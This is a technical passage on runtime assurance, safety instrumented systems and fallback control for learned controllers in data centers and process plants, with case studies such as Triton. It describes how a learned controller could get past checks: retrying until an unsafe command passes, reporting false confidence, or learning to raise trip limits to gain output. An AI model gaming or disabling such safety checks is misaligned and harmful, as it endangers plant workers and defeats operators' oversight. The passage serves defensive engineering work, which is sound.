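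Testing a switch against some attacks can't show that it will withstand all of them. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, ask when a safety guarantee holds for any controller at all, including one that knows the plant's true state and can see how the check works. Their guarantee rests on three requirements:

- The learned controller has no way around the check. If it can sometimes write directly to a valve, the guarantee fails.
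- The check decides which commands to allow as a set, and every command in the set leaves the plant recoverable. Commands outside the set cause a switch to the baseline controller.
- The baseline controller can keep the plant safe from every state in which it may have to take over.

Many checks instead test each proposed command separately. Suppose such a test wrongly passes 5 percent of unsafe commands. A controller that proposes only unsafe commands, and tries again after each rejection, gets one through with probability

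$$1-(1-0.05)^{k}$$

after $k$ tries, if the errors are independent. That is 40 percent after 10 tries and 92 percent after 50. If the errors are not independent, the figure for 10 tries can be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent.

This can happen even if the controller isn't malicious. Luo and colleagues' chiller-plant controller searches about 100,000 candidate actions at each step, and it may favor one that passed its measurement limits only because of a prediction error. Similar actions probably have similar errors, so the effect should be much smaller than the formula suggests, but testing one action at a time would not reveal the effect.

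Certifying the whole set removes this problem. For example, the check could allow only commands that are safe at every hall temperature between 28 and 30 °C. It could then pass an unsafe command only if the true temperature was outside that range, however many commands the controller tried.

The range has to cover all the measurements together. If 13 independent readings each have a 95 percent chance of being within their own range, there is only a 51 percent chance that all of them will be. With 50 readings, the chance is 8 percent.

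Over a period of operation, the chance of a violation is at most

$$\sum_{t}\alpha_t+\eta$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the chance that the allowed set at step $t$ contains an unsafe command, and $\eta$ is the chance that the safety case for the baseline controller is wrong. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. To keep the sum below 1 percent, $\alpha_t$ must average less than about one in ten million. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the allowed set exactly, without random sampling, and using a state estimate whose error bound holds for the whole period. The total risk is then the chance that this bound ever fails, plus $\eta$.

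The allowed set must also not expand in response to anything the learned controller reports. If the check relaxes its limits whenever the controller reports high confidence, a hostile controller will always report high confidence. Google's cooling software uses confidence only to discard actions before the rest go through two layers of safety checks, so a false confidence report can't loosen those checks.

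The bound doesn't depend on the learned controller, so engineers could replace the controller without repeating this safety argument for recertification. However, the theorem applies only when a single check evaluates all the commands together. If one PLC checks the supply temperature and another checks the airflow, they may separately approve the combination that heated the example hall to 40 °C.

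### States the sensors can't tell apart

Sometimes no check can be both safe and useful, because the sensors give too little information. Suppose two data halls give the same readings, but one has a hot spot between its sensors. Warmer supply air is harmless in the normal hall and overheats servers in the other. Wan and colleagues prove that

$$\alpha+\beta+\delta\ge 1$$

Here $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable chance that the allowed set contains an unsafe command when there is a hot spot, and $\beta$ is the chance that the check refuses the warmer air when there is no hot spot. The term $\delta$ measures how different the readings are in the two cases, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely distinct).

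If the readings are identical and $\alpha$ is 1 percent, the check must refuse the harmless change at least 99 percent of the time. An extra sensor that raised $\delta$ to 0.6 would reduce this minimum to 39 percent. Better software can't lower it using the old readings. Without a new sensor, engineers can show that the airflow never produces such a hot spot, allow only commands that are safe in both cases, or use the baseline controller.

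### False readings, compromised computers and wrong models

The learned controller, the decision module and the baseline controller may all use the same sensors. If a temperature sensor reads 5 °C too low, a decision module set to switch to the baseline controller at 29.6 °C will switch when the hall is actually at 34.6 °C. Setting the threshold at 24.6 °C would allow for this error but leave the learned controller little room to save energy. Damare and colleagues attacked the neural controller's inputs but did not test the decision module with false readings, so their results don't address this problem.

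A separate sensor for the decision module is a better defense, especially if the module acts on the higher of the two readings. An attacker then has to lower both readings. If one sensor reads too high, the only effect is wasted energy. The baseline controller can sometimes work without sensors. For example, Wang and colleagues used a maximum-cooling command in their comparison, 10 °C air at 15 kg/s, which needs no temperature reading. But a distillation column may have no fixed command that is always safe.

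If the decision module runs on the same computer as the learned controller, an attacker who takes over that computer may be able to disable the module. Nesti and colleagues separated the two on a single chip with a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine ran the neural network under Linux. The other handled the sensors and motor, ran the monitor and baseline controller, and checked that the network's commands arrived on time. This works for small robots, but both virtual machines depend on the same chip and hypervisor.

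In a plant, the PLC is already a separate computer that can enforce limits on the learned controller, as long as the controller's account can write only the setpoints that the PLC checks. But attackers have overridden limits in PLCs too, which is one reason to have separate shutdown hardware.

A wrong plant model can make the switch to the backup controller fail even without an attack. In an idealized simulation, Jäger and colleagues' robot stayed within its limit when the decision module looked one step ahead. On the real robot, wheel slip and delays made a one-step lookahead far too short. The table combines their results on three circular tracks, with each baseline controller separately and with both together. The researchers deliberately caused faults in the main controller.

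| Look-ahead | Takeovers by a baseline controller | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The longer look-ahead worked, but the team found it by trial, so the original proof doesn't cover it. Nesti and colleagues made a similar compromise with a monitor that checked only the pendulum's present state, although they acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next one. They saw no failures from this in their experiments.

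Plants also change after engineers have set the switching temperature. If a dirty heat exchanger makes the baseline controller need eight minutes instead of five, a hall that switches at 29.6 °C could reach 33.2 °C. Adding servers could make the temperature rise faster than 0.4 °C a minute. Operators should therefore remeasure the time the baseline controller needs and the rate of temperature rise after any equipment change, and at regular intervals in between.

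## Independent shutdown and protection systems

A software safety envelope can fail together with the sensors, network or computer it shares with the learned controller. In a chemical or gas plant, such a failure could cause an explosion or a toxic release, so these plants usually also have a safety instrumented system (SIS). An SIS usually shuts the process down when a measurement reaches a fixed limit, whereas a Simplex design keeps it running under a simpler controller.

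### What an SIS contains

A safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors, computer (the logic solver) and final elements, usually valves or breakers. If a learned controller overheats a steam-heated reactor, a separate sensor measures the temperature, the logic solver finds that it exceeds the limit, and a separate valve cuts off the steam, even if the controller keeps commanding more heat.

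The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process industries such as chemicals, oil and gas. The current edition of IEC 61511 counts every device from the sensor to the final element as part of the safety instrumented system (SIS), so even an excellent logic solver can't compensate for a valve that sticks (IEC, 2017). The first edition required a tripped system to stay in its safe state until someone reset it, and it required a manual emergency stop that didn't depend on the logic solver (IEC, 2003). Both rules allow exceptions if the plant's safety requirements specify them.

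A plant can claim much less risk reduction for an envelope in the ordinary control system. Under the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, a plant that claims its control system cuts a risk by more than a factor of 10 must build that system to the same standard as an SIS. Since 2016, a plant may count two protective layers within the control system, but only one if that system could cause the hazard, according to O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511*. A learned controller that writes setpoints could often cause the hazard.

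### Safety integrity levels

Engineers rate each safety function by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that it won't work when the process needs it. For functions that act continuously, they use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, give the ranges for each safety integrity level (SIL):

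| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

An idle valve can stick without anyone noticing, so plants run regular proof tests. If hidden dangerous failures occur at a rate $\lambda$ and tests are $\tau$ hours apart, a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average:

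$$\text{PFD}\approx\frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

Lundteigen and colleagues use hypothetical but realistic failure rates of 1 per million hours for a sensor, 0.1 for a logic solver and 3 for a valve, for a total of 4.1. Testing the equipment every 2,439 hours, or 3.6 times a year, gives a PFD of 0.005, which is SIL 2. Testing it once a year would give a PFD of 0.018, which is only SIL 1.

### How an optimizer can raise the accident rate

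A demand is an event in which the process reaches the trip limit and the SIS has to act. If the SIS is the only protection, the expected number of hazardous events a year is

$$H=D\times\text{PFD}$$

where $D$ is the number of demands a year. With one demand in ten years and a PFD of 0.005, $H$ is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005, or one event in 2,000 years. If a new optimizer runs the process closer to its limits and causes one demand a year, $H$ rises to 0.005, or one event in 200 years. The SIS is exactly as reliable as before, but the plant has ten times as many accidents.

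A small change in the setpoint can have this effect. Suppose the pressure in a vessel follows a normal distribution around its setpoint, with a standard deviation of 1 bar. If the optimizer moves the setpoint from 4 bar below the trip limit to 3.4 bar below it, the pressure will reach the limit about nine times as often. An optimizer that also reduced the standard deviation by 15 percent could use the higher setpoint without causing more trips.

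Assuming one demand in ten years is optimistic for a learned controller. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that designers can claim no better than 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, or about one in 11 years, for a control system outside the safety standards. HSE also expects them to consider control-system failures that would increase the demands on the safety system.

A safety function with more than one demand a year is no longer classed as low-demand. Under IEC 61511, a SIL 2 function must then keep working with one hardware fault, which may mean adding a second valve. Its rating can also change, because the standard allows high-demand functions to be rated by either PFD or hourly failure rate. Lundteigen and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't explain how to choose between the two. Their example equipment, tested every 2,439 hours, is SIL 2 by its PFD but only SIL 1 by its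 hourly failure rate.

The multiplication also gives too high a figure when demands are frequent. At 12 demands a year, it gives 0.06 hazardous events a year, but this equipment has only 0.036 dangerous failures a year. The calculated event rate equals the failure rate at about 7 demands a year, which is twice the number of proof tests. This helps explain why IEC, in a definition based on IEC 61508, also limits low demand to twice the proof-test frequency.

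More testing can compensate only up to a point. Lundteigen and colleagues considered a gas flare system with a mechanical backup. At 20 demands a year, the system's safety function would need a probability of failure on demand of 0.0005 and about 36 proof tests a year. They call this unrealistic and warn that such frequent testing would wear out the devices. They recommend giving some credit for real demands to which the system responded correctly.

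IEC (2003) required plants to compare the actual demand rate with the one they had assumed. The comparison is especially useful in the first months after an optimizer takes over. If the true rate is one demand in ten years, the chance of two or more independent demands in the first year is less than 0.5 percent, so a second trip that year would be a good reason to restore the old operating margins while engineers investigate.

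### Protection relays and equipment cut-outs

On a power grid, protection relays perform many of the functions that an SIS performs in a chemical plant. A relay measures the current or voltage on a piece of equipment and opens a breaker when it detects a fault. For example, a differential relay compares the current entering a transformer with the current leaving it. Many relays act within a few hundredths of a second, long before a controller that runs every five minutes could respond.

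Engineers set relays so that the one nearest a fault trips first and the others trip only if it fails. These settings assume certain grid layouts. A learned controller that switches lines can change the size of fault currents, and a relay may then trip too late or unnecessarily. The controller should therefore choose only layouts for which engineers have checked the relay settings.

In the December 2025 attack on Polish renewable energy sites, intruders entered through exposed network devices and disabled protection relays, according to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland’s energy infrastructure*. Electricity generation continued. Substations of the affected type usually have no staff on site, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, so operators rely on remote access that attackers can also exploit.

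Chillers have simpler cut-outs, which stop the compressor when the refrigerant pressure is too high, the motor draws too much current or the water is close to freezing. A pressure switch wired into the motor circuit works whatever the software does, but an attacker may be able to change a limit stored in the control panel. Servers that overheat also slow down and then shut off.

These devices protect machines but don't keep the service they provide running. A chiller that trips to save its compressor also stops cooling the data hall. *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, 2026) reports an attack that disrupted refrigeration at about 700 stores. In such an attack, a cut-out can save a freezer's compressor, but it can't keep the food cold.

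Commercial buildings and data centers are generally outside the scope of IEC 61511. The published accounts of learned controllers at Google, Meta, the Chinese data center and the two sites that Luo and colleagues tested don't mention an SIS. These sites probably have none, although their operators have not said so. Plants that handle materials as dangerous as those at the ENEOS and Fadhili sites normally have a separate SIS, but the published accounts of those two plants don't describe one.

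### Shared sensors, networks and workstations

The calculation above assumes that the cause of a demand doesn't also disable the SIS. A sensor shared by the controller and the SIS can do both. If it reads too low, the controller overheats the process and the SIS doesn't trip. At the failure rate Lundteigen and colleagues use, one shared sensor would cause about 0.009 hazardous events a year, more than 17 times the original 0.0005. IEC (2003) therefore prohibited sharing a device whose failure would both disrupt control and create a demand, unless an analysis showed that the overall risk was acceptable.

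The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes four arrangements of the control and safety computers:

| Arrangement | What control and safety share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No hardware, software or data connection |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes an engineering workstation |
| Common | The logic solver |

Integrated designs were becoming more common in 2017, but few plants used a shared logic solver for control and safety. An industry association says that security risks increase with integration. A shared engineering workstation is particularly risky because an intruder who controls it may be able to change both the learned controller's limits and the trips meant to catch its errors. However, complete separation requires staff to maintain two sets of tools and equipment. Vendors of integrated systems also use different hardware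 and software for control and safety, which reduces the chance that one design error will disable both.

If an optimizer can change trip limits, the trips lose the independence that the rating assumes. Trips stop production, so a policy rewarded for output could learn to raise the limits. IEC (2003) treats safety functions as adequately independent only if neither a failure in the other functions nor access to their programs can cause a dangerous failure. Trips that an optimizer can write to would not meet this test.

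Access to bypasses is just as dangerous. Technicians need to bypass a trip while testing it, but a function bypassed for 1 percent of the year, about 88 hours, has a PFD of at least 0.01 from the bypass alone. In the example, this raises the total PFD from 0.005 to 0.015 and lowers the function from SIL 2 to SIL 1. An optimizer should be able to detect an active bypass, so that it can keep further from the limit, but not activate one.

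### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers took control of Schneider Electric safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. They moved through the business and control networks to the safety instrumented system (SIS) and installed malware called Triton, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The malware could have stopped the controllers from shutting the plant down in an emergency. Instead, bugs in the malware made several controllers detect a fault and shut the plant down, and the resulting investigation uncovered the attack.

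The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes two emergency shutdowns. It accuses an employee of a Russian defense research institute of trying to make the safety system appear normal while it operated unsafely. According to the indictment, the employee's group later tried and failed to enter a US refinery company's computers. No court has tested these allegations.

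The plant had a separate SIS, but attackers could still reach it over a network. A SIL rating gives no protection against such an attack, because it is based largely on equipment faults. If an attacker disables the SIS, its PFD becomes 1, and every demand becomes a hazardous event. In the example, hazardous events would then occur once every ten years under the old controller and once a year under the optimizer. An attacker who also controlled the optimizer might be able to cause a demand instead of waiting for one.

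Schneider Electric fixed the vulnerability in June 2018 and later released a controller with stronger security, but some plants were still using vulnerable versions in 2022. The FBI recommends isolating safety networks, connecting their engineering workstations to nothing else, and triggering an alarm whenever a controller's physical key is in the programming position. It also recommends one-way gateways for software that needs data from the SIS. A learned controller could read the trip status through such a gateway but not change it.

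The standards have changed less since the attack. IEC had already added a security risk assessment to IEC 61511 in 2016. That edition, amended in 2017, was still the one on sale in February 2026, according to IEC (2026). Voting on a new edition of the first part of IEC 61508 closed on November 13, 2026. The new edition limits its security requirements to hazard and risk analysis and refers engineers to other standards for the rest (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

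### Hazards for which nobody designed a trip

An SIS responds only to hazards that engineers identified beforehand. Engineers usually base their hazard analysis on how operators and conventional controllers run the plant, but a learned controller may run it differently. The ENEOS controller's unfamiliar valve movements caused no reported safety problem, but a new way of running a plant can make a previously rare combination of conditions common.

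Units that are each safe on their own can also be dangerous in combination. IEC (2003) gives the example of many vessels releasing gas to one flare. Suppose the flare can handle two vessels at once, and an optimizer runs four vessels close to their pressure limits to increase output. A power dip could then trip all four and overload the flare, even though each trip worked correctly.

Pressure and temperature trips also don't detect slow wear, such as wear from repeated motor starts. A trip can also act too late if the learned controller makes the process change faster than the trip's designers assumed. Engineers should therefore repeat the hazard analysis for the full range of commands a learned controller can send, both before it takes over and again if that range expands.

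If no trip covers a hazard, the last protection may be an operator responding to an alarm. HSE typically assumes that operators fail to take the correct action one time in ten. Mechanical protection is often more dependable. A relief valve that opens under pressure needs no software or network, though it can clog. HSE's *Discipline guidance* calls for detailed inspection of any plant that relies on an SIS as its only means of reducing a risk.

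### Learned components inside safety functions

The main argument for putting learned components inside safety functions is that they could recognize a dangerous pattern across many measurements, while a conventional trip usually monitors only one. A learned detector might, for instance, detect the start of a runaway reaction before the temperature reached the trip limit. The argument is strongest for hazards that simple thresholds detect late or not at all.

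The main argument against relying on a learned component for protection is that nobody can check it line by line against a specification. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) argues that software trained on a finite dataset cannot directly meet the requirements of the functional safety standards, and that such systems need new safety designs.

Testing can't easily fill the gap. To show with 95 percent confidence that a PFD is below $p$, a detector must pass about $3/p$ independent, representative tests without a failure. That is about 300 tests for SIL 2 and 3,000 for SIL 3. Real demands are too rare to provide this many tests, so most would have to come from a simulator, which may omit the conditions in which the detector fails.

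Official positions are becoming more permissive. ISO/IEC's (2024) technical report discusses both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. A draft of the new IEC 61508, summarized in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, would cover some AI software, but in some cases only with extra requirements from a companion specification. Part of that specification was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

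For now, the safer arrangement is to keep the conventional trip and let a learned detector add shutdowns but never block one. The conventional trip's rating then doesn't depend on the detector. The main drawback is false alarms, since unnecessary shutdowns lose production and restarting a plant carries risks. A detector that checks the process every five minutes and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks would cause about ten unnecessary shutdowns a year. To cause only one in ten years, it could give a false alarm no more than about once in a million checks.

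## Returning to conventional or manual control

An SIS makes a plant safe by stopping it, but a data center has to keep cooling its servers and a grid has to keep delivering power. Their operators need a fallback, a planned way to run the system with conventional automation or by hand when the learned controller is off. To switch to the fallback, a person or an automated system has to detect that the learned controller should stop, take away its authority, start conventional control and check that conventional control works. Later, someone has to decide whether to turn the learned controller back on.

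### How much time a handover has

Suppose a data hall is at 24 °C, has a limit of 32 °C, and warms by 1 °C a minute when its cooling stops. It will reach the limit in (32 − 24)/1 = 8 minutes.

| Step | Manual fallback | Automatic fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | 2 min | 0.5 min |
| Deciding what to do | 3 min | None |
| Restarting equipment | 4 min | 4 min |
| Total | 9 min | 4.5 min |
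| Hall temperature when cooling returns | 33 °C | 28.5 °C |

Manual fallback is a minute too slow for this hall, so the fallback must be automatic. The starting temperature matters as much as the speed of the fallback. If an optimizer saves energy by running the hall at 28 °C, only four minutes are left, and even automatic fallback is too late. Bad setpoints usually warm a hall more slowly than a complete loss of cooling does, but the fallback has to cover both.

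Real handovers can take far longer. On July 15, 2026, a 3-millisecond voltage dip knocked out a chiller controller at a data center in the Netherlands. The controller then failed to send the water pumps the command to restart, according to Google Cloud (2026), which had servers there. The chillers still had power but shut down because no water was flowing, and construction work had put the backup cooling out of service. The hall reached 44 °C after two hours and five minutes. Staff got the water moving by switching the pumps from automatic to manual mode, and the cooling had fully recovered 4 hours and 41 minutes after the fault. Google doesn't describe the failed controller as learned, and it was apparently the kind of conventional equipment that a learned controller would fall back on.

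A plant can also pass a point after which restarting no longer works. When a voltage dip hit Microsoft's Sydney data centers in August 2023, staff had to go from roof to roof to restart 13 chillers manually. DatacenterDynamics reports that by the time they reached the last five, the water was so hot that the chillers' self-protection prevented them from starting. Those chillers came back three and a half hours after the dip, once staff had shut down servers and the water had cooled. The time budget for such a plant should therefore use the water temperature at which chillers will not start, if the plant reaches it before the servers' limit.

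### Liquid-cooled servers

Air-cooled halls typically had at least a minute, and often several, before servers had to slow down, according to ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a request for research from the professional body for cooling engineers. Liquid-cooled servers have much less. Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia (2017), in *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, switched off the coolant pumps of a rack and timed how long its chips ran before throttling, which means slowing themselves down to avoid overheating. These are the times for the most powerful of the three server types:

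| Processor load | Coolant at 20 °C | Coolant at 45 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34 s | 23 s |
| 25% | 82 s | 56 s |
| Idle | 353 s | 305 s |

At full load, warmer coolant cut the time by about a third, so an optimizer that raises the coolant temperature to save energy also leaves less time for a handover.

Those chips were rated at 160 watts, while ASHRAE calls for tests at up to 1,000. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the heat capacity of an eight-GPU AI server, including its metal and coolant, at 12,000 joules per degree. As a rough estimate, a server giving off 8 kilowatts would warm by 8,000/12,000 = 0.67 °C a second if all cooling stopped, or 20 °C in half a minute. The chips would heat faster than this average. Throttling should protect them at first, so a late fallback reduces computing capacity before it damages hardware.

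Nobody can diagnose a fault and restart a pump in 30 seconds. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates that a 5-kilowatt unit in orbit would use up a 25 °C margin in about a minute, and concludes that moving work to other servers is also too slow to protect the chips. The coolant therefore has to keep flowing during the handover. ASHRAE notes that data centers typically don't put chillers and pumps on battery backup.

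Wild (2026), in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, simulated a power failure in a chilled-water system. Without battery-backed cooling equipment or stored cold water, temperatures passed their limits within seconds. Battery power for pumps and fans helped a little, and a tank of chilled water helped most. Wild's employer sells this kind of modeling, but the simulated temperatures were within 0.2 °C of those in a live test. It would be sensible to make the learned controller unable to stop the last coolant pump.

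### Noticing the fault and removing authority

The simplest trigger for a fallback is that the learned controller stops sending commands. But if it normally sends one every five minutes and the PLC waits for two missed commands, the PLC can take 10 minutes to react, which is more time than the example hall has. A separate "still running" signal every 10 seconds would reveal the failure in about half a minute. A faulty controller that keeps sending plausible commands is harder to detect. Google's cooling system therefore also switches to a neutral state if the controller violates a safety constraint, as Gamble and Gao describe.

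| Trigger | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The running signal stops | Switch automatically |
| The plant nears the edge of its recoverable region | Switch automatically, as in a Simplex design |
| Redundant sensors disagree | Restrict the controller's range, and switch if the disagreement lasts |
| Performance falls below a benchmark | Switch at a convenient time and investigate |
| A backup chiller or pump goes out of service | Run further from the limits until it returns |

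In *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a learned component chooses the settings of a PID controller, and the controller returns to its original settings when a running performance score crosses a multiple of a benchmark. Such a performance trigger can catch a badly tuned controller that has broken no limit, but it works only after enough evidence has accumulated, so it is too slow to be the only protection.

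The PLC should then reject all commands from the learned controller, including those already queued and those a cloud service sends after reconnecting. Sending a stop command to the controller's server isn't enough, because the server may be frozen or under an attacker's control. The PLC also has to replace the last setpoints it accepted, or a setpoint chosen for a cool night may still be in force the next afternoon.

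### Bumpless transfer

Bumpless transfer means changing controllers without a sudden change in the command to the equipment. Suppose the learned controller has a cooling valve 40 percent open, and the hall is 1 °C above its target. The PI controller taking over (a PID controller without the derivative term) adds 10 percentage points per degree of error to an integral term $I$, which reflects past errors. If $I$ is still 75 from the last time this controller ran, the valve jumps to 10 + 75 = 85 percent. To prevent the jump, the controller calculates the integral that matches the valve's present position:

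$$I_0=u_{\text{last}}-K_p\,e=40-10\times 1=30$$

Here $u_{\text{last}}$ is the last command, $K_p$ is the gain and $e$ is the error. The PID function in a common family of PLCs does this calculation automatically, according to Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)*. MathWorks describes a similar tracking mode, in which the idle controller keeps adjusting its integral to follow the active controller. Without tracking, the idle controller's integral may keep growing because the idle controller can't correct the error. A command that starts smoothly can still swing quickly afterward, so Cheong and Safonov also reset the controller's other internal states.

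A smooth start can also preserve a dangerous condition. An engineer quoted by ISA Interchange says nearly everyone in his plants takes bumpless transfer to mean that the setpoint matches the current measurement when a loop returns to automatic. If the hall has already reached 30 °C, that convention would make 30 °C the new target, so the fallback needs its own stored setpoint.

If the learned controller only writes setpoints, the PID loops are still running, and the handover has to change the setpoints smoothly. Lowering the chilled-water setpoint from 10 to 7 °C at half a degree a minute takes six of the example hall's eight minutes. But changing it at once may start several chillers together, and *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* warns that opening a valve too fast in a shared coolant loop can cause pressure surges that exceed the pipes' rating.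 Engineers probably need a slow transfer for planned changes and a faster one for emergencies, limited only by what the pipes and motors can withstand.

A smooth handover between controllers does not guarantee stability. *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) notes that switching between two controllers can destabilize a plant that each would keep stable on its own. This is another reason to keep each controller active for a minimum time before switching again.

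### Checking the fallback and re-enabling the controller

Operators should check what the plant is doing, since a correct command may have no effect. In the Dutch outage, the chillers had power but no water. Flow meters and motor currents would show this. CISA and its partners also suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own observations.

A fallback that worked when engineers installed it may fail years later. If the servers' heat output has risen from 500 to 700 kilowatts, old rules may start the second chiller too late. A learned controller that retrains every day can hide this problem by adapting to the new load. Standby machines may also have deteriorated without anyone noticing. In Sydney, only one of the two standby chillers for the affected halls worked, according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. Operators should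 therefore retest the fallback after any change to the plant, even if the learned controller is working well.

Turning the learned controller back on too early can cause a second failure. Just after an outage, the water is warm and every chiller may be running, a condition that training logs rarely contain. It is safer to wait until the plant is back to normal, run the controller in shadow mode for a few hours, and then let it act only within a narrow range at first. If an attacker caused the fault, staff also need a trusted copy of the model. A Simplex design can return control automatically because a verified check still covers every command. Without such a check, automatic return is reasonable after a brief loss of connection, but a person should decide whether to return control after a safety violation.

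### Lost practice and automation bias

CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They don't measure this loss, but operators can miss out on a lot of practice. Before automation, the ENEOS operators together made about eight valve adjustments an hour, or roughly 70,000 a year. An operator who joined after 2022 may have had little practice. Someone taking over may also find the valves in positions no operator would have chosen.

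Another concern is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated output over information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labeled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct mistakes when this took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favorably.

Experts doing their own work seem less prone to automation bias. Of the 13 studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), seven used experts on realistic tasks. Four of those seven found no bias, and the other three found much weaker evidence of it than the remaining six studies did. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) likewise found participants from the US Military Academy less susceptible than the general public. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that research is divided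 on whether time pressure makes the bias worse.

None of these experiments measured how fast a control-room operator takes over a plant, so their results can't be used for the "noticing" and "deciding" times in the budget. The ENEOS operators who telephoned to ask whether they could stop the controller were, if anything, too suspicious of it, though years of good performance could make them less so. The finding about effort suggests a simple precaution, which is to let operators switch off the controller with a single action and without anyone's permission.

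People who step in can also make things worse. Trading at CME, a large derivatives exchange, stopped for more than 10 hours in November 2025 after staff and contractors at its data center failed to drain the cooling towers properly before freezing weather. CME said the first repair attempts aggravated the problem and led several chillers to fail, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). CME had a backup site but didn't move to it because the information available at the time suggested a short outage.

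### Running by hand after an attack

In December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but the companies went without some remote control for much longer. In March 2019, ransomware hit the aluminum producer Norsk Hydro. The company kept many of its plants running by switching to manual operation, though its extrusion business lost a large amount of output. All four companies had equipment that people could operate on site and staff who knew how to operate it.

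Manual operation is harder when an attack reaches the local controls, as in July 2026, when attackers locked the PLCs at US water utilities. Operators then need switches and gauges that work without the PLC, and enough people to reach them.

Operators also can't reproduce an optimizer's control by hand. A controller with 12 setpoints and a five-minute cycle can make 144 changes an hour, while the ENEOS operators made about eight valve adjustments. A manual fallback should therefore use a few cautious, fixed settings, even though this raises the energy bill.

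### Forcing a fallback on purpose

An attacker may only want to turn the optimizer off, and triggering a false alarm could be enough to do that. If Google's 30 percent saving is accurate, the same cooling would take 1.43 times as much energy (1/0.7) under conventional rules. For a cooling plant that averages 1 megawatt under the optimizer, a day of forced fallback would use about 10 extra megawatt-hours, costing roughly $1,000 at $100 per megawatt-hour.

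Losing cooling capacity could cost the operator much more. If the operator has added servers because the optimizer gets more cooling out of the same chillers, conventional control may not be able to cool them all on a hot day. Repeated false alarms may also lead staff to loosen the triggers or switch them off, which would help an attacker who later sends harmful commands.

A false alarm can shut down cooling equipment or force staff to leave the building. According to OnMSFT's *Last month’s Azure downtime in Europe*, a faulty fire alarm at a European Azure data center caused its air handlers to shut down, and parts of the site then overheated. At Brookhaven National Laboratory (2026), an accidental release of fire suppressant set off gas alarms, and staff had to leave a data center building for two hours. Most computing services kept running, but during that time nobody could have operated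 the cooling by hand from inside the building.

Requiring a second confirmation would stop many false alarms, but it would also delay a real switch. The delay isn't worth it for safety triggers, because an unnecessary fallback usually does far less harm than an overheated hall. Confirmation makes more sense for performance triggers, which are less urgent. The best protection is a fallback that can carry the full load on the hottest day, because an attacker who forces a switch to it can do little more than raise the electricity bill.

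### Drills and days without the optimizer

A drill should measure the times in the budget instead of assuming them, and it has to use a realistic load. In the experiment by Alkharabsheh and colleagues, idle chips with 45 °C coolant lasted 13 times as long as fully loaded ones, so a drill at low load could make a slow fallback look adequate. A full-load test on live servers is risky, so engineers can instead run a brief test, record how fast temperatures rise, and estimate the rest with a simulation that they have checked against measurements.

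These drills should include voltage dips. Besides the Sydney and Dutch outages, a dip took every cooling unit offline at an Azure site in the Netherlands in November 2025, as W.Media's *‘Thermal Event’ at Microsoft Azure data center causes an outage* reports. A dip can stop the chillers, the learned controller's server and the conventional controls at once, so testing each one separately may miss this combined failure. After the 2026 outage, the facility's staff put the chiller controllers on a portable battery supply, and Google planned monthly joint emergency drills for its storage service.

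Drills can also improve the order in which staff do tasks. Microsoft now restarts the chillers with the highest heat load first. It temporarily raised the Sydney night team from three technicians to seven, but concluded that three would have been enough if they had restarted the chillers in this order.

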